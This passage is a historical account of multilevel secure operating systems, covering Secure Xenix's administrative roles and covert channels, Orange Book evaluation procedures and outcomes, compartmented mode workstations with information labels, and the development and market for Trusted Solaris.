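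The label rules resembled those of Multics, and users could likewise create upgraded directories. These directories created a covert channel, because Xenix would not delete a directory that still contained files. A Secret process could try to delete a Top Secret directory, and the result would show whether a Top Secret process had emptied it.

The designers closed a similar leak in the error messages. Suppose a Top Secret user repeatedly grants and withdraws a Secret user's permission to read a Top Secret file. The labels forbid access either way, but if the system checked permissions first, the Secret user would see two different errors and could read the changes as a signal. Secure Xenix therefore compared the labels first.

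### Registering a user with a Secret clearance

Suppose a site wants to register a new analyst who has a Secret clearance. Under Gligor's division of roles and Secure Xenix's login rules, the work goes as follows:

1. The system programmer has already installed the system and left maintenance mode.
2. The security administrator logs in under her own name. On a B3 system she must also take a separate, recorded step to assume the role.
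3. She creates a user ID that nobody else will ever receive, sets a first password, assigns the analyst to a group and enters Secret as his maximum level. The group and the terminal have maximum levels too, which she also controls.
4. The account administrator sets up billing for the new account.
5. The analyst logs in and may request any label up to the lowest of the three limits. If he, his group and the terminal all have Secret as their limit, he can work at Secret or below.
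6. The auditor can check the record of the new clearance against the site's paperwork.

Steps 2 and 5 need a trusted path, like the one in SCOMP, so that a hostile program cannot imitate the login prompt and collect the security administrator's password. A site can give administrators dedicated consoles, which the TCB keeps separate from other terminals, or the vendor can build a trusted path that works from any terminal. Class B2 required a trusted path for login, and B3 also required one for changes to the security tables.

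Secure Xenix was stricter than Multics about where people logged in. If an analyst cleared only to Secret tried to log in at a Top Secret terminal, Multics gave him a Secret process. Secure Xenix treated the attempt as a login fault and wrote an audit record, on the assumption that he was probably in a room where he didn't belong.

The security administrator can set a user's clearance without anyone else's approval, so she could enter Top Secret instead of Secret. She could also downgrade a Top Secret file. Because the roles are divided, someone else can discover this later, but by then the data may have leaked. A rule that two people must approve each new clearance would have prevented more than dividing the roles did, but neither B2 nor B3 required one.

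### Set-user-ID programs

In Unix, a set-user-ID program runs with the permissions of its owner instead of those of the person who starts it. For example, users cannot be allowed to edit the password file directly, so to change a password they run a program that can edit the file but changes only their own entry. On ordinary Unix, root owns many of these programs, and a mistake in one can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

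According to Schauffler, some early attempts to remove the superuser also removed the set-user-ID mechanism. Secure Xenix kept the mechanism but made it safer. Users could no longer alter an existing set-user-ID program, and a Trojan horse could no longer create one that would give its victim's permissions to someone else. The owner could still write the program badly, and Lee states that the operating system cannot protect users from such mistakes of their own.

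The labels limited the damage from such mistakes. A set-user-ID program changes the identity that the system uses for discretionary checks, but not the label of the process. If an analyst working at Secret finds a flaw in a program owned by a colleague with a Top Secret clearance, he may be able to read all the colleague's files at Secret and below, but the kernel still blocks access to the Top Secret ones.

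### The power that remained

Somebody must be able to repair the trusted software itself, and that person can defeat every other control. Gligor ranks the system programmer above all other roles. The system programmer can change the kernel, the label tables and the auditor's files, and does some of this work before the audit programs have even started, so there may be no record of it. Secure Xenix confined this power to maintenance mode, which shortened the time in which someone could abuse it but did not reduce what the person could do in that time. (Administrators of the GPU clusters that hold model weights have comparable power.)

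Gligor proposed several precautions:

- Programmers should work on a separate development machine, or remove the classified data first by changing the disks or overwriting the memory.
- A second system programmer should check the work of the first.
- The login program can refuse to admit one system programmer unless another is logging in too.

These are good measures, but the Orange Book did not require the two-person rule. Any change to the TCB, even by an authorized programmer, could also invalidate the system's rating.

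A security administrator and an auditor who collude can defeat the rest of the scheme by raising a clearance, copying the data and removing the record. Dividing root's power still raises the number of dishonest people needed from one to two, which is a real gain for a large site with independent staff. LINUS IV, an experimental secure Unix from 1984, had split root's power among a security officer, an operator and an administrator. *Semi-secure UNIX variant* quotes its developers as admitting that any of the three could still subvert the system, though the other two would have a good chance of noticing.

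Most of the gain disappears if one person holds all the roles. Gligor left the assignment of people to each site's management, so a rated product could run with a single administrator who knew every password. This was a particular problem for Secure Xenix because it ran on desktop computers. A computing center with a dozen mainframes could staff six roles, but an office with a few PCs would rarely have had six suitable people, or even two. Separate roles would still have helped a lone administrator a little, since a mistake or a hostile program in the operator role could not change clearances.

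Physical access was a weakness for the same reason. The guide left physical security to the site. A mainframe is kept in a locked machine room, but a PC/AT may be next to the user's desk. Anyone who can remove an unencrypted disk can read it on another machine, bypassing the kernel.

Formal assurance did not fill these gaps, so even at A1 the security of the most powerful functions depended largely on code review and the honesty of the staff. In 1989 there was no generally accepted formal model of system administration, so Gligor did not apply the formal model requirement to the administrative functions. He also left them out of covert channel analysis, on the grounds that sites screened their administrators and reviewers had searched the code for Trojan horses. Everyone in these roles needed clearance to the highest level on the machine.

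### Two ratings and few buyers

IBM transferred the system to Trusted Information Systems, the company of Steve Walker, who had proposed the government's evaluation center. The company won two B2 ratings for Trusted Xenix but found few buyers. The product showed that a Unix system could work without root and pass a B2 evaluation. Multics had passed its own B2 evaluation only because its evaluators made many concessions.

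Most Unix sites kept the old arrangement. In 1995 Badger, Sterne and colleagues wrote in *A Domain and Type Enforcement UNIX Prototype* that Unix security still often depended on many privileged programs and on careful work by expert administrators. They knew the alternative well because they worked for Trusted Information Systems.

Little published evidence shows how sites that bought such systems assigned the roles, but vendors' manuals suggest that many customers wanted to keep root. Silicon Graphics gave its labeled Unix, Trusted IRIX/CMW, separate accounts for an administrator, an auditor, an operator and a security officer, alongside root. *Planning Your Trusted IRIX/CMW System* describes one mode without a superuser and another that kept one. According to the manual, keeping the superuser makes administration simple and flexible, but also makes it easier for an administrator to break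 security by mistake. The manual does not show which mode customers chose, but a vendor would have had little reason to support root on a high-security product if nobody had asked for it.

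## How long evaluations took and what they certified

Trusted Xenix was one of very few products to reach class B2. Lipner counts 76 completed Orange Book evaluations between 1984 and 1998. Of these, 15 were at B2 or above, including only four at A1, while 28 were at B1, 32 at C2 and one at C1. The count treats new versions separately, so there were fewer distinct products, and it includes a few databases and network components.

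### From proposal to listing

The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures* (2023), a recent copy of a document from the late 1990s, describes the process as follows:

1. **Proposal.** The vendor answered a technical questionnaire and forecast demand, with separate figures for the Defense Department, intelligence agencies, other agencies and private buyers. The NSA checked the company's finances and accepted only firms incorporated in the United States.
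2. **Technical assessment.** Evaluators checked whether the design and the written evidence were complete. They could send the vendor away for advice or end the attempt.
3. **Preliminary review.** A larger team decided whether the vendor was ready for evaluation.
4. **Design analysis.** The vendor taught the evaluators how the system worked internally. They studied the hardware, software and manuals, then wrote an initial assessment for a Technical Review Board.
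5. **Testing.** The team explained its test plan to the board and tested the product at a site the vendor provided.
6. **Final report.** The team added the test results to its assessment and presented them to the board. The board made a recommendation, and NSA managers decided on the rating.
7. **Listing.** The product went on the Evaluated Products List, which the NSA published twice a year.

The official evaluation began only with the design analysis. As late as 1992, evaluators advised vendors who were still designing their products. Later procedures required a complete design first, which probably shortened the official evaluation more than it shortened the vendor's wait.

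The NSA also judged whether a product would sell. It preferred products with a good market share but could accept one that filled a gap in the list. This helped multilevel systems, which had few competitors, although their vendors still had to show that agencies wanted them.

### Two to seven years

Start and end dates are available for four high-class evaluations.

| Product and class | Start | Rating | Duration | Meanwhile |
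|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOMP, A1 | Third quarter of 1982 (request) | Probably December 1984 | Just over 2 years | The government published the Orange Book in August 1983 |
| Multics, B2 | December 1982 | September 1985 | 33 months | Honeywell ended Multics development in mid-1985, before the rating |
| BLACKER, A1 | About 1986 | 1991 | 5 years | MITRE had expected such devices around 1987 |
| Gemini Trusted Network Processor, A1 | Third quarter of 1988, for B3 | June 1995 (final report) | Almost 7 years | Intel began selling the Pentium, a newer processor than any the evaluators covered, in 1993 |

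The two earliest evaluations were the shortest, even though the government was still finishing the criteria when they began. Four cases are too few to establish a trend, and the evaluators did not cause all of the delay. Gemini, for example, raised its target from B3 to A1 partway through. These durations are also a poor guide to C2 and B1 evaluations, where the evaluators had less to examine.

Long evaluations did the most harm to products that changed quickly. Peter Neumann remarked that a vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the time an evaluation ended, and this was much more true of Unix workstations than of encryption gateways.

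### Keeping a rating

A rating applied to one release of the software on particular hardware, so even a small revision could leave a vendor selling an unrated product. The NCSC responded in 1987 with the ratings maintenance program, which at first covered only classes up to B1. By the late 1990s the NSA required every vendor with a product under evaluation to take part.

Suppose a vendor with a B1 rating adds support for a new disk controller. As the programmers make the change, the vendor security analyst, an employee with government training, checks whether it affects security. The vendor then reruns its security tests, adding more where necessary. When the release is ready, the vendor presents all the security-relevant changes to the Technical Review Board. If the NSA approves them, the new release gets the same B1 rating and its own entry on the list.

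At C2 and B1, the vendor did all the analysis. This was faster than a new evaluation, but the government had to trust the vendor's judgment about which changes mattered. That was a reasonable compromise for classes that were expected to offer little resistance to a skilled attacker.

A rating could also cover only a configuration that most people did not use. Microsoft's Windows NT had a C2 rating in 1996, but MacKenzie and Pottinger note that the rating required a stand-alone machine with its floppy drives disabled. An office that connected Windows NT to its network was therefore not using the rated configuration.

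### Disputes over the criteria

The first ratings, in 1984, showed that vendors had misunderstood what the Orange Book required, even though they had helped to shape it. A draft from May 1982 had named real or planned products as examples of each class. It listed IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files on mainframes, under C2, but RACF received only a C1 rating.

No available document gives the reason. According to Lipner, discussions at the time centered on RACF's failure to ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the machine too much. A competing product, ACF2, included it and earned a C2 rating at about the same time.

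The written requirement was clear in that case, but others were not. The authors had worked on computer security together for years and shared an understanding of terms such as "named objects", to which a C2 system had to control access. The final version left out the examples, and the other people who had to apply it disagreed with vendors about whether named objects included the channels through which running programs exchange messages. If they were included, the vendor had to add access checks and audit records for them. Another dispute was over how far login and auditing rules applied to operators, who could already handle the machine and its tapes.

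In 1985 the evaluators opened a discussion forum on Dockmaster, the center's Multics system, and by 2000 it had more than 2,500 entries. An entry from March 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", which gave vendors little basis for planning a budget or schedule.

A former employee of one vendor told Lipner about an unusual distributed system whose trusted computing base ran on a dedicated microcomputer. The evaluators also demanded an isolated trusted computing base on a computer used only for administration, although no ordinary user or untrusted program could attack it. They made the vendor write a tool to report access rights in a form they could understand, because they were unfamiliar with the system's own method. The NCSC eventually set up a formal process for interpreting the criteria, but vendors found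 it opaque and one-sided.

This account comes mostly from the vendors, and Lipner had been a manager at one of them. The evaluators had to treat competitors consistently, so they could not accept whatever each company thought reasonable.

The Orange Book's guidance treats covert channels slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. In a comment printed in *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024), Marvin Schaefer, an Orange Book contributor, attributes the figure to Roger Schell and says that he and Daniel Edwards did not agree with it.

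For C2 and B1, the Orange Book required a user's guide, an administrator's manual, test documents and a fairly short description of the design. By the mid-1980s, evaluators wanted much fuller design documents, arguing that they could not otherwise understand the systems well enough to rate them. Vendors often had incomplete or outdated internal documents, so they hired people to write new ones, which the evaluators read but the developers did not work from.

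By the late 1990s the NSA had defined four standard documents for C2 and B1 evaluations:

- an overview of the architecture
- a summary of the interfaces that affected security
- an explanation, requirement by requirement, of how the product met the criteria
- an index to the tests

Vendors could reuse existing material, which made the work more predictable, but there was still more of it than they had expected from reading the Orange Book.

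### "Training wheels" and "C2 by '92"

The NCSC had expected vendors to get their existing products rated C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build new systems for B2 and above. The center's staff informally called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels".

The 1982 draft would have made B1 easier to reach, because it required labels but did not require the system to stop a program from writing classified data into a file with a lower label. The final version added that requirement so that programmers could write an application for B1 and run it under the same rules at higher classes. This was sensible if labels were going to be used everywhere, as the drafters assumed.

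By 1990, Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems rated B2 or above. Three products had reached B1. Lipner writes that it had also become clear that commercial customers did not need mandatory controls and would not use them.

Meanwhile, in 1987, a national policy committee set a lower target by requiring agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the NCSC adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". Class C2 does not require labels, so an agency could comply without buying a multilevel system.

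The policy increased the number of evaluations, but mostly after the slogan's target date. Vendors had completed only 30 of the 76 evaluations by the end of 1992, and they completed another 28 in 1994 and 1995. Most companies submitted their standard operating systems, and it became hard for agencies to buy a commercial system that had not gone through a C2 evaluation. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the same features without the program.

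B1 evaluations also increased, though part of the increase came from repeat evaluations. At the higher classes, vendors finished older projects and updated existing products such as SCOMP, but started no new projects.

### The market circle

The waivers that reduced SCOMP's sales were part of what MacKenzie and Pottinger call a "vicious circle". Slow evaluations made secure products expensive and outdated, so agencies bought other products. With fewer sales, each copy had to cover more of the fixed cost, which raised the price again.

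In a 1999 mailing-list discussion quoted in *Product Evaluations* (Smith, 1999), the security researcher Peter Gutmann estimated that a commercial A1 system would take three to five years and cost perhaps $15 million to $20 million. If it sold 30 copies, about as many as SCOMP, each buyer would have to contribute $500,000 to $670,000 to cover that cost, before hardware, support or profit. With 3,000 buyers, each would contribute $5,000 to $6,700.

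Each waiver made sense to the office that requested it, which got a better computer for less money. The waivers harmed other agencies, which later had fewer secure products to choose from. Only a central authority that refused waivers could have prevented this, and it would have had to make some offices accept worse computers for years.

The Orange Book also excluded some products that might have been cheaper. It tied strong assurance to a long list of functions, so a simple device with excellent evidence behind it did not fit the scale. The pairing was meant to let program managers use a rating without knowing what went into it. European governments preferred to separate assurance from function, partly because they thought the size of American A1 systems made verification so hard.

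Customers outside defense did not enlarge the market for labels either. Banks worried more about unauthorized changes to their records than about disclosure, and they had no clearances or classification levels. Civilian agencies did not think they faced the same attackers as the military. For most of these customers, the functions of division C were enough.

### The Common Criteria and the 2014 decision

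The NCSC evaluated only American products, so other countries set up their own programs. A company that sold in both the United States and Europe might have to pay for two evaluations. The Common Criteria replaced these programs. According to Lipner, 17 countries conducted evaluations under it by 2014, and nine more accepted the results.

At first, evaluation work changed little. Laboratories still required extensive design documents, and national authorities still issued frequent interpretations. High assurance remained difficult to certify. In 1999 Smith, who had worked on LOCK, saw no way to evaluate a product above EAL4 except perhaps through the NSA, and he expected that no commercial product would justify meeting the NSA's demands. The XTS-400 later reached EAL5, so evaluation above EAL4 was possible, at least for a company that already had a B3 product and government customers.

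In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University, a prominent critic, considered the scheme sound but "not cost-effective". More seriously, Lipner reports that independent researchers found many flaws in commercial software from the late 1990s, and that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. This is strong evidence against evaluations of ordinary commercial systems, but weaker evidence against those of B3 and A1 designs, because so few existed to attack.

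Steven Bellovin, a network security researcher, had reached a similar conclusion much earlier. After a worm spread through the internet in 1988, he reread the Orange Book and found nothing in it that would have stopped the attack. A senior colleague suggested that B3 would have, since it required a thorough search for bugs, but Bellovin did not believe a search would find them all. In his contribution to Neumann's report, he adds that most recent security problems have been in applications rather than kernels. This is a fair criticism of the Orange Book as general advice, but a weaker one of labels, since they can limit what an attacker reaches after taking over an application.

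In March 2014 NIAP, the American authority, stopped doing broad evaluations of operating systems. According to Lipner, it said the security benefit did not justify the cost. Laboratories would instead run narrowly specified tests of particular functions.

NIAP still follows this approach. It issued a heavily revised protection profile for operating systems in August 2015. Its *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2025) is version 5.0, and another text of that version (NIAP, 2026) is dated March 20, 2026.

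sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems Version 4.3* lists the preceding version at EAL1, the lowest assurance level. That version's objectives are accountability, integrity, management, protected storage and protected communications, and none is specifically about separating classifications. It also assumes proper users and proper administrators, whereas the Anderson panel in 1972 was most worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account.

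Certification is still compulsory. The DoD Inspector General (2025) cites a national policy that requires all commercial IT products bought for national security systems to comply with NIAP's requirements. For some technologies, the NSA's *CSfC Components List*, a catalog of commercial products for protecting classified data, also requires certain choices within the profiles.

Since February 2025, NIAP has required a profile to cover a product's core functionality. atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* describes this as the main purpose for which the vendor markets the product. A company that sells an operating system mainly for its labels would therefore probably need a profile that includes labels. In May 2025, NIAP also tightened the rules on which known vulnerabilities keep a product off its approved list, according to atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*.

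These rules do not remove the older limitation of ratings. As Zorz (2026) explains in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, a certificate identifies the version and configuration evaluated but does not establish whether the product is secure today.

### Lipner's verdict and the case for enforcement

Lipner credits the Orange Book with making vendors more aware of security and starting a process that led to international cooperation. But he concludes that the program did more harm than good because it diverted researchers and companies into "blind alleys", including mandatory security and its formal models, excessive documentation, and discretionary features that customers never used.

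He repeated the judgment in 2024 in his contribution to Neumann's report. He wrote that industry tried to build multilevel systems, but neither the government nor anyone else bought them. He blamed the difficulty of using them and the falling price of personal computers, which made it affordable to give people a separate machine for each level. Bellovin calls multilevel security a dead end.

One could argue that the government never gave the systems a fair chance, because it asked for high security and then waived the requirement. A participant in the market told MacKenzie and Pottinger much the same thing. The "C2 by '92" policy gives this argument some support, since vendors submitted their products once a rating became hard to avoid.

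Some of the people who wrote the Orange Book also defended its technical basis. Schell continued to promote security kernels and said they had worked well in the field. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer describes the criteria as a distillation of what many researchers considered the soundest principles, and writes separately of their "misuse".

Stricter enforcement would probably have produced more systems at B2 and above, but it would have been much harder than enforcing C2. Vendors could usually meet C2 by adding features to a product they already sold, while B2 often required a new design. Enforcement also would not have made labels easier to use. The NSA, which was responsible for the criteria, tried multilevel security on Dockmaster. Tom Van Vleck, who helped build the label features of Multics, recalls that the site modified the rules in ways that were "probably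 'illegal'". This suggests that the NSA itself had trouble working within the criteria, and that unwilling buyers were not the only problem.

Lipner's verdict is therefore convincing for general-purpose computers, but too broad for guards, where STOP still has customers. Neumann also sees possible uses in tightly controlled settings. He thinks earlier projects relied too heavily on software kernels and too readily assumed that the hardware was sound, and he proposes starting again on CHERI, a processor design that restricts which parts of memory each piece of code can access.

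## Compartmented mode workstations, Trusted Solaris and the trusted Unix market

Most vendors of labeled Unix systems in the 1990s aimed for class B1, and many designed their products for intelligence analysts. An analyst may need satellite images from one compartment, intercepted messages from another and a Secret report from a military command, all side by side on the screen while she writes. Earlier labeled systems let her read data at lower labels from a single session, but to write anything at another label, she had to start a new session or switch to another copy of the operating system.

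The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wanted to connect commercial workstations to its data systems and asked MITRE how to do this securely. *Compartmented Model Workstation* (Cummings, Fullan and colleagues, 1987) describes MITRE's prototype, the compartmented mode workstation (CMW). In compartmented mode, every user has a Top Secret clearance, but not every user may see every compartment. While writing the security requirements, the team tried to build each one into the prototype, and it found a workable approach for all of them. The modified workstation could still run off-the-shelf programs without access to their source code.

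The DIA issued its requirements for compartmented mode workstations in 1987 and formal evaluation criteria in 1991. It also standardized how the workstations encode labels, because the intelligence community needed many of them and they had to exchange data (Oracle, *Compartmented Mode Workstation Labeling*, 2014).

Vendors described a CMW as "B1-plus", according to Nextgov's *Compartmented Mode Workstations still in demand for secure applications* (1996). It had the functions of class B1 plus labeled windows, labeled networking, a trusted path and finely divided privileges. The extra requirements added more function than assurance. That was reasonable for machines whose users all had Top Secret clearances, but it would have been a poor choice for a system open to uncleared users.

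### A second label that follows the data

The Orange Book's labels, which the DIA's documents call sensitivity labels, did not suit the way analysts write reports. John Woodward, one of the prototype's developers, explained why in a paper printed in Nazario's *Security Labels for Open Systems* (1990).

Intelligence reports carry markings as well as levels and compartments, and these markings were difficult to represent as categories. One marking, NOFORN, means that foreign nationals may not see the report. A site could create a NOFORN category and give it to every American user. But the originator of a report may make an exception for one foreign officer, and a single category cannot represent this exception. Removing the category from the report would open it to all foreigners, while giving the category to the officer would open every NOFORN report to him. The site could create a separate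 category for each exception, but it might run out of categories, and the security administrator would have to keep track of them all. Other markings, including some codewords, have nothing to do with access, so categories are unsuitable for them.

Analysts also had to choose a label before they knew what a report would contain. An analyst who guessed too low could not read all her sources, while guessing too high overclassified the report, and someone had to downgrade it before the people who needed it could read it. Even copying a Confidential file while working at Secret produced a Secret copy. In an IBM patent, *Integrity mechanism for data transfer in a windowing system*, Carson, Ranganathan and colleagues (1996) observe that users tended to work at the highest level they could to see everything, so even trivial files ended up with that label.

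The DIA's answer was to keep the sensitivity label and add an information label.

| | Sensitivity label | Information label |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The process or file as a container | The data currently inside |
| Contents | Level and compartments | Level, compartments and markings |
| When a process creates a file | The file takes the process's label | Unclassified, because the file is empty |
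| When data moves | Stays the same | Rises to cover the new data |
| Use in mandatory access control | Decides access | None |

The information label "floats" as data moves. When a process reads a file, the system combines the file's information label with the process's own. When the process then writes to another file, the system combines the process's updated label with that file's. For instance, combining Secret NOFORN data with Top Secret data produces the label Top Secret NOFORN. The level and compartments in the information label can never exceed those in the sensitivity label.

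Suppose an analyst works at Top Secret {A, B, C} and writes a report from sources in compartments A and B. The report's sensitivity label is Top Secret {A, B, C}, because she could have included data from any of the three. Its information label shows only A and B. Woodward called this a "downgrading hypothesis", which an authorized person can use as a guide when lowering the sensitivity label to Top Secret {A, B}.

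Graubart, also from MITRE, argued in *Dual labels revisited* (1988) that the second label let users handle lower-level data without changing levels and still label that data correctly. Woodward also suggested using the second label to find viruses, by giving suspect programs a unique marking and then searching for files that had picked it up.

The information label was only a hint, however. If the analyst opened a file from compartment C in her word processor and used none of it, the label would still rise to include C, because the system tracked only what a program read. A program left open all day could therefore accumulate nearly every marking on the machine. The label could also be too low if a hostile program moved data through a covert channel. Someone still had to read the report before downgrading it. Sun later dropped information labels from its products.

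### Labeled windows and the trusted stripe

On a CMW, each window shows the label of its contents. MITRE's prototype used a trusted window manager, the program that moves windows and draws their frames. Berger, Picciotto and colleagues (1990), in *Compartmented mode workstation*, report that it let users work easily at several levels and kept the security information relatively unobtrusive.

Sun Microsystems' *Trusted Solaris User's Guide* (1997) describes how this worked in a commercial product. At login, the user chose a single-level or multilevel session and set its highest label. She could then open workspaces (separate virtual desktops) at different labels and bring a window from one workspace into another, so that a Confidential window and a Secret window appeared together.

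A strip along the edge of the screen, called the trusted stripe, showed the active window's sensitivity label and the information label that the system would give to whatever the user typed. It also displayed a symbol when the user was communicating with the trusted computing base (TCB). An application could draw a convincing imitation of a password box in its own window, but it could not put the symbol on the stripe. Users therefore had to remember to check the stripe to detect the imitation.

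### Why the X Window System was hard to label

Almost all these workstations used the X Window System, which MIT had developed. One program, the X server, controls the screen, keyboard and mouse. Applications connect to it to draw their windows and receive the user's keystrokes and mouse clicks. The designers of X assumed that programs sharing a screen could trust each other.

This assumption undermines mandatory access control, because only a connection between each application and the server is visible to the kernel. A Top Secret program can pass data to a Secret one through the server without either program opening a forbidden file. The developers of a later labeled Linux had the same problem. *Securing The X Window System With SELinux* says that the system's policy does not regulate communication between applications through the X server, and that a program can also use the server to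 attack other programs or mislead the user.

Copying and pasting was particularly awkward. When a user selects text in X, the program displaying it becomes the owner of the "selection", and other programs request the data from that program rather than from a central clipboard. The transfer takes several messages in both directions. Even ownership of the selection can serve as a covert channel, because a high program can claim and release it in a pattern that a low program can observe.

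Vendors therefore had to put labels inside the X server and add the server to the TCB. Trusted Solaris created separate windows, selections and other shared X data for each label, according to Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide*. This is polyinstantiation, in which several objects share one name and a program can access only those its label permits.

Sun also had to restrict how programs controlled the keyboard and mouse pointer. According to Sun's developer documentation, preserved by OpenIndiana (2009), menus and some dialog boxes could not take the keyboard away from another program, because the user might then type into a file with the wrong label. A program could move the pointer into another window only if the mandatory and discretionary rules gave it access to that window.

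A large X server inside the TCB was acceptable at B1 but would have been very hard to justify at B3. Epstein, McHugh and colleagues (1993) built a prototype called TX to the B3 architectural requirements. It ran a separate, untrusted copy of the X server for each level, so a fault in one copy would not by itself expose another copy's windows. The prototype showed that a more secure design was possible, but the CMW vendors mostly modified the ordinary server.

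### Pasting from a Top Secret window into a Secret one

The DIA's rules let any user paste data upward, into a window with a higher sensitivity label. Only users with a special privilege could paste downward. Carson and colleagues describe IBM's design for this, in which a trusted program called the Selection Manager stands between the two applications. Suppose an analyst wants to copy a Secret paragraph from a Top Secret report into a Secret message:

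1. She selects the paragraph, and the program displaying the report becomes the owner of the selection.
2. She pastes into the message window. The message program asks the X server for the text, and the server sends the request to the Selection Manager along with the labels of both sides.
3. The Selection Manager finds that the destination has the lower label and checks whether the analyst may downgrade data. If she may not, it displays an alert, refuses the request and records the attempt.
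4. If she may, a box asks her to confirm the downgrade, and the system records her answer. The Selection Manager also checks the discretionary permissions.
5. The Selection Manager creates a hidden window with the report's label and asks the report program to put the text there. The report program never learns the identity of the real destination.
6. The Selection Manager takes ownership of the text, so the report program can no longer change it.
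7. The analyst can now inspect the text, correct its information label or cancel. The system rejects an information label higher than the destination's sensitivity label.
8. The system writes a copy of the text to the audit trail. Only after this does the Selection Manager give the text to the message program.

Step 6 prevents a Trojan horse from showing the analyst a harmless sentence and substituting a secret one after she approves it. Carson and colleagues say that a competing CMW from SecureWare, a supplier of secure Unix software, allowed this substitution and sometimes delivered data before approval. Their criticism is specific enough to take seriously, although they worked for IBM and were seeking a patent, which gave them an interest in finding faults.

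The hidden window matters more when the user pastes upward. Without it, a high program could signal a low one by requesting the selection on behalf of different windows. The low program can still detect a request for its data, but the confirmation box keeps a hostile program from sending thousands of such requests unnoticed.

The design cannot ensure that the analyst understands what she is approving. A hostile program could encode Top Secret data in the spacing of a harmless-looking paragraph. For types of data it did not recognize, IBM's Selection Manager displayed the raw numerical codes, which few people could check. A guard's filter can also miss hidden data, although an automatic filter is not affected by fatigue.

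Trusted Solaris also had a Selection Manager. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris User's Guide* says it asked for confirmation when a user moved data between windows with different labels or user IDs, and blocked the transfer if the user's account lacked authorization. A marketing manager at the database company Informix told Nextgov that having to save and audit every cut and paste had made some systems "very slow and bulky," but he gave no measurements.

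### Trusted Solaris

Sun began developing labeled versions of its Unix in about 1985. *Unix security additions* (Flax, 1991), written by an Apple employee, reports that in March 1991 Sun was still working on a compartmented mode workstation (CMW), while Apple's had already passed its evaluation. Sun's first such product was SunOS CMW, followed by Trusted Solaris 1.2 in 1995 and version 2.5 in 1997.

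By then Sun had spent 12 years and $50 million, and sales were still unimpressive, according to Route Fifty's *Sun finds Net creates users for secure OS* (1997). Sun had repeatedly stopped and restarted funding because customers were not buying. It had also worked with the NSA for eight years without getting a certificate. Joe Alexander, the product manager, blamed this on the evaluators having to defend their work to their peers. The DIA, which had asked the NSA to certify the workstations, also lost patience and withdrew from the arrangement.

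Sun's managers said certification had put Trusted Solaris at least a full generation behind standard Solaris. Trusted Solaris 1.2 could not use several processors efficiently or run multithreaded programs, so its buyers could not take full advantage of Sun's servers, which were built for both.

Trusted Solaris 2.5 was much closer to ordinary Solaris. It could run most existing Solaris applications, including the Netscape web browser, which earlier versions could not. Administrators logged in under their own names and then assumed limited roles. Root remained as one of these roles, mainly because many commercial programs required it during installation. A checking tool helped administrators judge whether a program was safe to add. Sun had already moved one feature into standard Solaris 2.6, where customers could restrict each user to particular commands and graphical tools without using labels.

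Trusted Solaris 7 came out in 1999, and Sun released Trusted Solaris 8 on November 20, 2000. Sun said the new version had no superuser account and divided root's privileges among several users (Daukantas, *Sun releases Trusted Solaris 8*, 2000). Standard Solaris 8 had been shipping since early that year, so the delay between the standard and trusted versions had fallen to about nine months.

Trusted Solaris cost far more than standard Solaris. Trusted Solaris 8 was $2,595 for a machine with one or two processors and $100,000 for one with 17 to 32, plus $995 for the discs and documentation. Sun Microsystems gave standard Solaris 8 away and charged $75 for the discs. Sun reduced the gap in April 2003 (Fisher 2003, *Sun Rolls Out Trusted Solaris for x86*). The new prices were $999 for a standard edition of Trusted Solaris and $2,495 for a certified edition (CRN, *Sun Launches First Trusted Solaris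 For Intel x86 Platform*).

Sun obtained its certificates in Europe, where it completed an evaluation equivalent to B1 by 1996 and submitted Trusted Solaris 2.5 for another. In 2002 an updated release of Trusted Solaris 8 became the first operating system certified against the Labeled Security Protection Profile at EAL4, according to Reed's *Trusted Solaris 8 4/01 OE obtains marketplace first in security certification* (2002). Two years later the British authorities reissued their report as CESG's *Common Criteria Certification Report No. P170* (2004), which also covers a profile for administrative roles and an assessment of how Sun fixed flaws.

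### The customers

Almost all the known buyers were military. In 1996 military buyers could order Trusted Solaris through two purchasing programs, Air Force Workstations and Common Hardware/Software. In 1997 Sun counted more than a dozen federal contracts, including one with NASA. These arrangements only made the product available to order, so they do not show how many copies buyers installed.

Nextgov gives numbers for some competing products. SCO, a company that sold Unix for PCs, had the largest programs:

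- The Defense Message System used SCO's CMW on the machines that issued users' cryptographic credentials. It had 57 in operation and 600 on order, and might eventually need 5,000.
- The Air Force's command system for transport aircraft had 350 to 400.
- The maintenance program for the F-22 fighter had 100 and might need 2,500.

Hewlett-Packard (HP) had sold CMWs in the hundreds, chiefly to the Navy. The US Pacific Command used Digital's version.

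Vendors had designed the CMW for people who worked at several labels all day, but many of these machines were not on analysts' desks. By the mid-1990s, much of the new interest was in gateways and servers, where few users saw a label. The credential machines had one fixed job, and Trusted Computer Solutions was using Sun's CMW to build servers that connected networks from Top Secret down to Secret. The Navy planned to move its Radiant Mercury guard to HP's CMW. Two banks had bought Virtual Vault, an HP web security product built on a CMW. Sun told Route Fifty that the growth of the internet had "brought people to our door".

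The F-22 program and the aircraft command system were exceptions because both gave CMWs to ordinary users. One attraction of SCO's product for the command system was that, unlike rival systems, it could run Windows 3.1 programs.

### What became of the products

The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report AT&T System V/MLS* (1989) covers one of the first labeled Unix products. About a dozen vendors offered labeled Unix systems during the following decade. Some of the dates in the table are approximate.

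| Vendor and product | Rating | On sale | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T System V/MLS | B1, 1989 | From about 1989 | AT&T sold its Unix business to Novell in 1993 |
| Apple A/UX CMW | B1, by March 1991 | Early 1990s | Apple ended A/UX in the mid-1990s |
| Sun SunOS CMW, Trusted Solaris | European B1 equivalent; EAL4 with labels, 2002 | Early 1990s to mid-2000s | Sun moved labels into standard Solaris |
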